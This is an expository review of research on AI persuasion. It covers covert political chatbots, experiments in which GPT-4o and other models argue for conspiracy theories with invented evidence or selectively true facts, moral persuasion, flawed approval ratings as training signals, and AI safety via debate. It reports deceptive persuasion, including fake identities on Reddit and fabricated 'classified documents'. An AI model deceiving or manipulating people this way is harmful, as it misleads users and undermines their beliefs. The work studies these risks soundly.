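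A chatbot can persuade a larger share of its audience than an advertisement does and still win fewer supporters, because fewer people agree to talk to it. Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000 people. If 500 of them see an advertisement and it persuades 1% of those, the campaign gains five supporters. If only 30 agree to a long conversation with a chatbot and it persuades 10% of those, the campaign gains three.

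Persuading voters seems to cost less with AI than with traditional methods, though the difference is smaller than AI's laboratory results would suggest. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen's team that, including the price of reaching people, each persuaded voter costs $48–75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods.

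Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most direct test outside the usual setting, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two answers.

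Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The comparison supports that conclusion for subjects that seldom come up, but it doesn't show that covert arguments are weak when people hear them, since the two treatments also differed in how much argument each person received. The experimental chatbot opposed whatever its user already believed, so its effects on a whole population would partly cancel out. A popular chatbot that nudged everyone in the same direction could have a larger total effect, even if it moved each person by only one point.

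In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible in politics, and he finds no evidence of them. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of sudden mass persuasion, but weaker evidence about smaller effects, which are hard to separate from everything else that changes public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, though nobody has shown that this works at scale.

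In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments. His best guess is that current AI is more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional, if persuasion is defined broadly to include building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. He also thinks the donation result sounds more impressive than it is, because giving away part of an unexpected pound may have little to do with ordinary donations.

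However, laboratory tests can also understate how persuasive a model is when it is free to deceive, as one case in the review shows. OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's written arguments with human ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly used the same model to run accounts on the forum, those accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The accounts used false identities, including those of a trauma counselor and a victim of rape. But the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the accounts did not have to persuade anyone to listen, and the comparison does not show how much the lies contributed.

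### What persuaded people pass on

An idea spreads beyond a persuasive conversation only if the people it persuades go on to persuade others. They are poorly equipped to do so, because the AI's advantage came from supplying dozens of claims in a few minutes, and few people would repeat 37 claims to a friend. Retelling also removes this kind of detail, as it did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. Someone who does retell the argument would probably be about as persuasive as the randomly recruited people in the 2026 study, who had about a third of the AI's effect.

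Suppose each person the chatbot persuades tells five others, each of whom has a 5% chance of being persuaded. The idea's contagiousness is then 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the same holds for every later convert, each person the chatbot persuades leads on average to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 persuaded people, including the first. Most of the idea's reach would come from the chatbot's own conversations, and the idea would stop spreading soon after they ended. If converts' opinions faded, they would have less time to persuade others.

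Under these conditions, the companies and campaigns that run chatbots have more influence than listeners over which ideas spread. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a developer's choices about what the chatbots argue for and how carefully they check their facts could matter more than a small improvement in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

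Individual claims may spread differently from the opinions they supported. A striking false statistic is easier to repeat than a long argument for a housing policy, and someone might still remember it after their view of the policy has returned to what it was. The follow-up surveys measured opinions and donations, so they don't show how many of the false claims participants later repeated.

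## Chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The first large experiment on chatbots and conspiracy theories tested only debunking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them for their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with some of them for three rounds of conversation and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest. Debunking lowered belief by about 20%, and the effect was as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true.

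The model's evidence seems to have been the main reason the debunking worked. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same three researchers with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of the conversation. Debunking still worked when the model was brief, and when participants knew that it wanted to change their minds. It failed only when the model had to persuade people without counterevidence.

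One result from 2024 suggests that a fluent model can't produce convincing evidence for every claim. About 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments, and the model did not significantly lower their belief in it. This group was only about 26 people, too few for a precise estimate.

### The two-sided test

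*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether truth gives an advantage. Across them, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

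Starting with uncertain people makes the comparison fair. A committed believer has little room to move up the scale and a committed skeptic has little room to move down, so testing one direction on each would compare different kinds of people. Here the two groups differ only by chance and in what the model argued. If most of the theories are false, the advantage of truth is

truth's lead = average fall when the model argues against − average rise when it argues for

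Some of the theories may be true, and others are unresolved, such as the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Counting a true theory as false shrinks truth's measured lead. If one theory in ten were true, and truth had the same lead on each, that theory would cancel out the lead from one of the other nine, so the measured lead would be 80% of the real one.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the results were:

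| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Truth's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 4.8 | 11.2 | +6.4 |

In the first experiment, truth's advantage was plausibly between about −4 and +1 points, so a large advantage is unlikely. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the model in the first experiment and about as effectively, so OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference.

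The averages don't show how much the size of the shifts varied. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Misleading arguments more often produced small shifts, which suggests that they persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking persuaded fewer people to give one up altogether. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who starts at 55 has to reach near certainty, at 95, to rise by 40 points, but only has to drop to 15 to fall by as much.

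### Better ratings for the misleading model

Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale. They also found the misleading model more collaborative and thought it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 points after conversations debunking one. The standard model produced the same pattern.

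Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgment while the misleading one affirmed it. Novelty may also have helped the misleading model, since readers could not have seen an invented document before.

These ratings would be a poor evaluation signal. The gap in argument strength is about a third of a standard deviation, so if the ratings were roughly normal, a randomly chosen misleading conversation would outscore a randomly chosen debunking one about 59% of the time. In the earlier example of training on approval, a preference close to that, 60%, raised a model's endorsements of a false belief from 20% to 65%.

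### Correction

Everyone who had talked to the misleading model then learned that it might have used false or fabricated information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim in a second chat. In the first experiment, belief fell by about 18 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

So the new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least within minutes and under ideal conditions. The participants had confirmed that they understood they had probably heard false claims, and the correcting model had the exact claims to rebut. Someone misled in ordinary life usually wouldn't be told so or get a point-by-point reply. The correction also came last, and no group heard the debunking before the misleading case.

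### Telling the model to be truthful

For the third experiment, the researchers removed the model's permission to invent evidence and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". They instructed it to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

They used automated fact-checks, like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, to score the accuracy of claims supporting the assigned side, typically 10 to 20 per conversation. Claims that scored below 40 out of 100 counted as false. The share of pro-conspiracy claims that were false fell from 26.5% to 5.9%. Arguing for the theories raised belief by about 5 points, nearly two-thirds less than in the first experiment, while debunking worked almost as well as before.

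Two things caused the fall. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't really do so. It often began by advocating the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.8, the remaining 85% must have raised belief by about 8.2 points:

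0.85 × 8.2 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8

When the truthful model did argue for a conspiracy theory, its effect was about two-thirds of the standard model's. Roughly half of its improvement over the standard model came from weaker arguments, and the other half from changing sides. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for the theory if asked, debunking was ahead by about 3 points, a much smaller advantage than the headline comparison suggests.

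The third experiment was also exploratory. Its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. The instruction also changed in two ways at once, so withdrawing the permission to invent evidence might alone have produced some of the improvement.

### Misleading people with true claims

A model can mislead people using only true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a model arguing that the US government staged the attacks of September 11 could truthfully say that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks to justify an invasion of Cuba, but leave out that the Kennedy administration rejected the plan.

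Presenting only some of the facts can make a theory look likely even when the full evidence is strongly against it. Suppose there are 20 independent facts about a theory, of which five are twice as likely if the theory is true and 15 are twice as likely if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all 20 should end up with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the theory (2¹⁵ / 2⁵). Someone who hears only the five favorable facts, and takes them for a fair sample, will end up with odds of 32 to 1 in favor, or 97%. Fact-checking each claim would not catch this error, because all five are true. A listener who knew how the speaker had chosen the facts would discount them, but participants rated the misleading model about as unbiased as the debunking one.

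A high accuracy score for individual claims doesn't guarantee an honest argument. Among the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. Accuracy was not randomly assigned within each experiment, so these conversations may have been about theories that were easier to defend.

### Believing a theory and posting about it

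One participant in the first experiment was unsure whether the government used aircraft trails to control people's behavior. The model described "classified documents" and laboratory findings of metals in the air. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and they wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help bring about change. A person who reacts like that may spread the theory, but someone else might be just as convinced and keep quiet for fear of looking foolish.

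The fourth experiment measured belief and sharing separately. Its 1,272 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4. The models had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Before the conversation, each participant wrote a social media post about their theory, as they naturally would, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Afterwards they wrote and rated a new post, then rated the original again.

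Five models, which did not know what each participant's chatbot had argued, rated every post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers took the middle rating and calculated

sharing score = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing / 100

The score runs from −50 to 50, and a post that someone would never share scores 0. Suppose a participant's belief rises from 50 to 64. Their first post wonders about the theory, with a stance of 60, and they are 40% likely to share it, for a score of 4. Their second post argues for the theory, with a stance of 80, but they are now embarrassed by it and only 15% likely to share it, for a score of 4.5. Their belief has risen by 14 points, but what they would contribute in public has barely changed. Debunking could change public posts more than belief if people who abandon a theory become eager to warn others.

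Costello and colleagues' 2024 study provides some evidence of such eagerness. After debunking, participants were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their former theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their interest in joining protests supporting the theory, already low, did not change significantly. That study had no misleading model for comparison, and both studies relied on what people said they would do, not on observed behavior. Neither measured how many readers a post would reach or persuade, so they can't show how contagious a theory is.

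### When a model refuses

GPT-5.2's refusals in the fourth experiment point to a different kind of protection. Costello and colleagues describe the chance that a model deceives someone as the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Refusing lowers the chance that it tries but doesn't change how often it succeeds when it does. If a model refused nine requests in ten and raised belief by 14 points whenever it complied, its average effect would be 1.4 points, even though its arguments were as misleading as any other model's.

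The main analysis of the fourth experiment included refusals. This is the right choice for estimating what users would encounter, but a low average for a model that refuses doesn't show that its readers can tell truth from falsehood. Refusal also depends on the model recognizing a request as harmful, and an unsound argument about ethics rarely looks like a request to promote a conspiracy theory.

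### Where truth does have an advantage

The choice of uncertain participants may have made the persuasive advantage of true claims look smaller than it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. An advisor, usually a model, argued for an assigned answer that was either right or wrong. Among participants who disagreed with the model and were 50% confident in their own answer, it was about as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones. Among those who were 90% confident, it persuaded an estimated 77% of those who had been wrong and 60% of those who had been right.

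This fits Mercier's view that people check messages against what they already believe, since someone with no settled belief has little to check them against. But even when participants were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time.

Truth also helped the persuaders. Models abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when it was false and in 1 of 1,467 when it was true. In the experiment that compared models with people, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. More skilled persuaders may depend less on whether their claim is true.

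Jones and colleagues point out another problem with interpreting these results. The true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. A model may argue better for whatever answer it would give by default. If so, truth would have no advantage on questions the model gets wrong.

### Applying the results to moral claims

Debunking relies on facts, and its effect is smaller when few are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points in each case, compared with 12 to 17 points in the 2024 study. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the attacker, the model relied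 less on evidence and more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet. That advice suits an event that investigators will soon explain, but not a question that waiting won't settle, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in two directions on moral views, which can't be scored against known correct answers. In the experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. Each version moved people toward its own theory. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the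 differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

When the two theories imply opposite answers to a dilemma, at most one of the models can have moved people toward the right one. The experiment can't show which, and even if one model had a much larger effect, that might only mean its theory is easier to defend in a short chat.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 130 people in Japan a language model's counterargument to whatever they had first decided about two versions of the trolley problem. 32% reversed their judgment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 37% reversed their judgment about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. People who were less confident at first were more likely to reverse. Everyone received a counterargument, so some may have changed their minds just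 from thinking again. Because the model argued against both answers, if there is a right answer, at least some of these reversals must have been away from it.

An instruction to be truthful would help with only part of a moral argument. One such argument is that fish feel pain, that pain matters equally whoever feels it, and that people should therefore stop catching fish in ways that hurt them. A fact-checker can look up research on the first premise, but no source settles the second. The accuracy check used by Costello and colleagues deliberately left out moral and political evaluations. A model told to be truthful would have to rely on its existing view of the second premise, so the instruction would favor that view.

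People are also unlikely to learn from experience that a model gives bad moral advice, because moral questions don't come with feedback on the right answer. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants never found out the right answers. A model that had argued for the wrong answer in four conversations persuaded 89% of them in the fifth, compared with 90% for a model that had argued for the right answer all four times. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%.

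## Moral arguments judged by readers and philosophers

Readers react to moral arguments even when nobody can tell them the right answer. They give money, change their minds or rate one piece of advice above another, and philosophers judge such arguments professionally. Any of these reactions could work as an evaluation signal if sound arguments tended to get more favorable reactions than unsound ones.

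### A contest for an argument that raises money

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had tried several times to write arguments that would persuade people to give to charity. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whose life had improved thanks to donations. Across this line of research, moving stories raised donations and arguments did not. Schwitzgebel wondered whether he and his colleagues had written weak arguments. In 2019 he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000 for an argument that worked, half for the author and half for a charity of the author's choice. Entries had to be dry philosophy, without storytelling, particular individuals or vivid emotional appeals.

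*Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes how the contest organizers chose the winning argument. They picked 20 entries from about 100, looking for arguments that fit the spirit of the contest, took varied approaches and seemed likely to convince. About 2,500 people recruited online each read one of these. They then learned that one in ten would receive a $10 bonus, and decided how much of it they would give to one of six charities. The five arguments with the highest average donations went into a second round with about 335 readers each. Another 471 people read part of a middle-school physics text instead.

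| Text | Main idea | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and Lindauer | A small sum can prevent a child's blindness | $3.98 |
| Nook | Giving does good, is good in itself, spreads and feels good | $3.86 |
| Mannino | Keeping $10 is like exposing children to malaria for $10 | $3.84 |
| Blackburn | You would expect others to help someone you know | $3.52 |
| Hege | Almost everyone agrees that charity is good | $3.32 |
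| Physics text | None | $2.58 |

All five arguments clearly beat the physics text, but the differences among the five could be due to chance.

The philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry, about trachoma, an infection that can slowly blind children in poor countries. They state that as little as $25 can prevent someone from going blind. They argue that most people would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and that a poor child's pain surely counts more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. They conclude that it is good to support a charity that treats trachoma.

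One premise is shakier than it looks. When the organizers asked about the $25, Singer and Lindauer cited an estimate of $7.14 per treatment with a 77% cure rate, which they had raised to allow for inflation and to be cautious. That comes to about $9.27 per cure. But the argument needs the cost of preventing a case of blindness, which is higher if some of the cured children would have kept their sight anyway:

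cost per case prevented = cost per cure / share of cured children who would have gone blind

Before inflation, $25 is enough only if that share is at least 37%. If it were 5%, the cost would be about $185. The conclusion could still hold, since $185 is less than a thousandth of the $250,000 that some parents would pay. But the readers saw only the $25 figure and would presumably have given just as much whether or not it was right.

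Donations would be poor evidence that an argument is sound even if the organizers had verified every fact. The earlier stories raised donations without making any argument, so the contest entries may have worked mainly by making people think about children in need. To test whether the reasoning mattered, the researchers would have had to give some readers the same facts with a faulty inference. Every entry argued for donating, so they would also have had to test arguments for keeping the money, much as Costello and colleagues tested both sides in their experiments. The same limits apply to the fundraising experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional canvassers.

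*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports a later experiment that tested 90 of the entries with 8,982 people. Arguments raised more money when they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve or emphasized large benefits at low cost. Some of these features are relevant to whether people should give, since a large benefit at low cost is a good reason to donate if the figures are right. Addressing counterarguments, which philosophers expect from a careful argument, was among the less predictive features. But the arguments' writers chose which features to combine, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

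### Readers who prefer a model's moral advice

Ratings seem closer than donations to a judgment of quality. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) used ratings to compare language models with people in two studies, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In one, 501 Americans rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly above those by other participants. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

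The researchers called this *perceived* moral expertise. Readers rated advice "correct" if they thought it was right, and nobody had an independent answer to compare it with. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage.

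*Discerning What Matters* (2025) notes that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Similarly, a model could earn high ratings for moral advice by predicting what its readers already think.

Style may also have affected an earlier comparison. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral explanations without knowing who had written them, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style.

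In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) gave GPT-4 a sample of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's writing to imitate. They recruited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), along with business students and people online. When participants chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's without knowing the sources, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the true rate among experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. When other participants rated single pieces of advice, the difference between GPT-4 and Appiah was too small to distinguish from chance.

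In a second experiment, with 642 people, participants chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time when they didn't know the sources and 46.8% when labels revealed them. The advice was identical, so some participants were responding to the label rather than the reasoning. Meincke and colleagues call the advice high-quality but acknowledge that people rated its substance and smooth delivery together. Their expert panel doesn't solve this problem, because experts can also like a well-phrased answer.

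Other research has found faults that such ratings could miss. Maier, a researcher, warned in a PsyPost interview that compelling moral advice from a language model isn't necessarily sound. His team found that models favored inaction more strongly than people do. Unlike people, the models were also biased toward one of the answers "yes" and "no", so rewording a question could change the advice.

An argument's success in changing people's moral views is no better evidence that it is sound. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was on a nine-point scale and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to raise ratings below five and lower those above five without revealing this aim, so two people who started on opposite sides of the midpoint would hear opposing arguments about the same event.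 In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the moral theory a chatbot argued from also affected how people evaluated social and political policies. Such experiments can show that moral persuasion lasts and carries over to new questions, but a mistaken theory could have both effects.

### Philosophers and the order of moral cases

Researchers can test whether professional philosophers are better judges than volunteers, even without knowing the right answers, by changing something that should make no difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people read moral cases, including the diverting and pushing versions of the trolley problem. Order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

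The order in which philosophers read the cases also affected the principles they accepted afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. About 62% of philosophers who read the diverting case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the pushing case first.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and think about how they would respond to variants of the case. Everyone rated the diverting case and a case of either pushing a person or dropping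 one through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

Diverting the trolley received an average rating of 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Order therefore also changed how many people gave both cases the same rating:

| Group and cases | Same rating, diverting case first | Same rating, diverting case second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, diverting and pushing | 24% | 45% |
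| Everyone, diverting and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The shift among specialists looks larger than among other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists, that could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that philosophers were less affected than other academics. Neither the delay nor familiarity with the cases nor a settled opinion about them weakened the effect.

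These numbers put a rough upper limit on how reliable the specialists were. Whether two actions are morally equivalent can't depend on which one a person reads about first. If they are equivalent, 26% of the specialists were right in one order and 56% in the other, an average of 41%. If they aren't, 74% and 44% were right, an average of 59%. At best, then, the specialists did little better than a coin toss. This measure is crude, because someone who sees a slight moral difference might still give both cases a 4.

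Wording also affected people's choices. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In problems of this kind, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, and 32% did when the same options described how many would be saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

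The effect on general principles was less stable. In the 2015 experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they read the diverting case first and 62% when they read it second, so the earlier result did not replicate.

### What philosophers might still be good at

When experiments found biases in laypeople's moral intuitions, the usual reply was that philosophers' training protects them from such biases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that this "expertise defense" was easy to test by giving philosophers the same cases. The results count against its simplest version. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested five biases and found that expert ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople on some of them, but did not think this was enough to save the defense.

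It might be reasonable for order to change someone's rating, since reading about the push may remind them of a consideration that also applies to the diverting case. But participants who had to think about variants before answering should then have needed the reminder less, and order affected them just as much. Trolley cases may also be too familiar to philosophers to be a fair test, because many would be recalling a position rather than judging afresh. But order should affect a recalled position less than a fresh judgment.

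A better defense of philosophers is that they are trained to evaluate arguments, while the experiments mostly asked them to judge cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Having philosophers rate particular criticisms in a structured way may make better use of this skill, whereas a model trained on their verdicts about cases could reproduce their order effects. But evaluating arguments is hard to separate completely from judging cases, since moral arguments often start from a verdict about a case.

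### How a feeling of clarity ends the search for mistakes

A reader who evaluates an argument also has to decide when to stop checking it. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people often use a feeling of clarity as a rule of thumb for when to stop. The rule is useful because this feeling usually comes with understanding, and nobody has time to investigate everything. In later work, Nguyen adds that limited beings can't avoid relying on such insecure shortcuts.

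People can feel that they understand a subject when they don't. Those who do understand it can easily sort new cases, see connections, produce explanations and communicate them to others. A system of ideas can make all of this feel easy even if its explanations are wrong. Someone who designs such a system to manipulate others has an advantage over an honest teacher, who has to fit the system to the facts. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a quick explanation for almost anything, and bureaucratic measures that reduce complicated values to a number.

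Suppose an argument has six steps, one of which is faulty, and a reader checks them in random order until the argument feels clear. A reader who stops after two steps has a one-in-three chance of finding the fault, while one who stops after five has a five-in-six chance. Readers could therefore miss the fault more often in a smoother version of the same argument, because they would check fewer steps. A model trained on readers' approval could learn to write the smoother version without anyone intending to mislead.

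Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that experiences that seem clear can even compel people to believe something against the evidence. This claim is stronger than Nguyen's, which requires only that people stop inquiring too soon. Both arguments are philosophical and don't measure how often these effects occur. Clear writing can also help a careful reader, because faults are easier to find when the author states each step plainly.

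### The red button and the green button

Adriano Mannino's entry in the donation contest begins with a red button that would give you $10 and expose four children to a serious risk of malaria. Pushing it seems selfish and cruel. Now suppose someone puts $10 in front of you. You can keep it, or push a green button to spend it on mosquito nets that protect four children. If you keep the money, you have $10 and four children face the risk of malaria, just as if you had pushed the red button. Mannino concludes that anyone who wouldn't push the red button should push the green one.

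The argument is short, symmetrical and easy to retell, but it gives a faulty explanation of why pushing the red button is wrong. Mannino writes that putting $10 above the children's interests is "precisely why pushing the red button seemed so problematic". But pushing the button also creates the danger, so a reader's horror could come from either feature or from both. Someone who keeps the $10 makes the same trade-off but doesn't create the danger, so the horror doesn't automatically carry over.

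Running the argument backwards makes the gap easier to see. Keeping $10 that someone has put in front of you doesn't seem cruel, and pushing the red button would leave you and the children in the same position. By the same reasoning, pushing it isn't cruel either. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, although it relies on the same comparison. The similar outcomes don't show which of the two verdicts to revise.

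The order of Mannino's cases may also help to persuade. In the trolley experiments, people judged diverting the trolley more harshly after reading about a more disturbing case, and Mannino's readers read about the red button first. They still kept an average of $6.16 of the possible $10. Presumably few of them would have exposed children to malaria for that amount, so most probably didn't come to see the two choices as equivalent.

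People may still have a duty to give the money away. Some utilitarians think that failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it, and the argument would work with that premise. But the premise is one of the most disputed claims in ethics, and the argument gives a reader who rejects it no reason to change their mind.

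## Debates scored for persuasiveness and for logic

Mannino's readers might have noticed the gap in his argument if someone had tried to point it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to point out the gaps in each other's arguments. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the one that said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In later versions, the judge is often a weaker model.

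The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater trained to win should learn to be honest, because its opponent would expose any lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no answer. A judge who stopped early could have felt certain and been wrong, because the debaters had not yet revealed a fact that only they knew. Each debater gives its best reply to the last statement, so the debate follows a single line of argument and never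 has to cover Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

In theory, such a debate can settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob identifies a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. This works only if Bob can always tell which half contains the mistake, which the theory guarantees by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

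### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Debate had an early success in a test where the debaters knew something the judge didn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about long science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for three rounds, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judge saw only their arguments, but software marked each quotation that really came from the story. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong in half the cases, and the judge could question the model.

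| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because the debaters defending right answers gained more from the selection. When the judges heard from only one adviser, greater persuasiveness made them less accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore favor the truth if an equally persuasive opponent argues against every falsehood.

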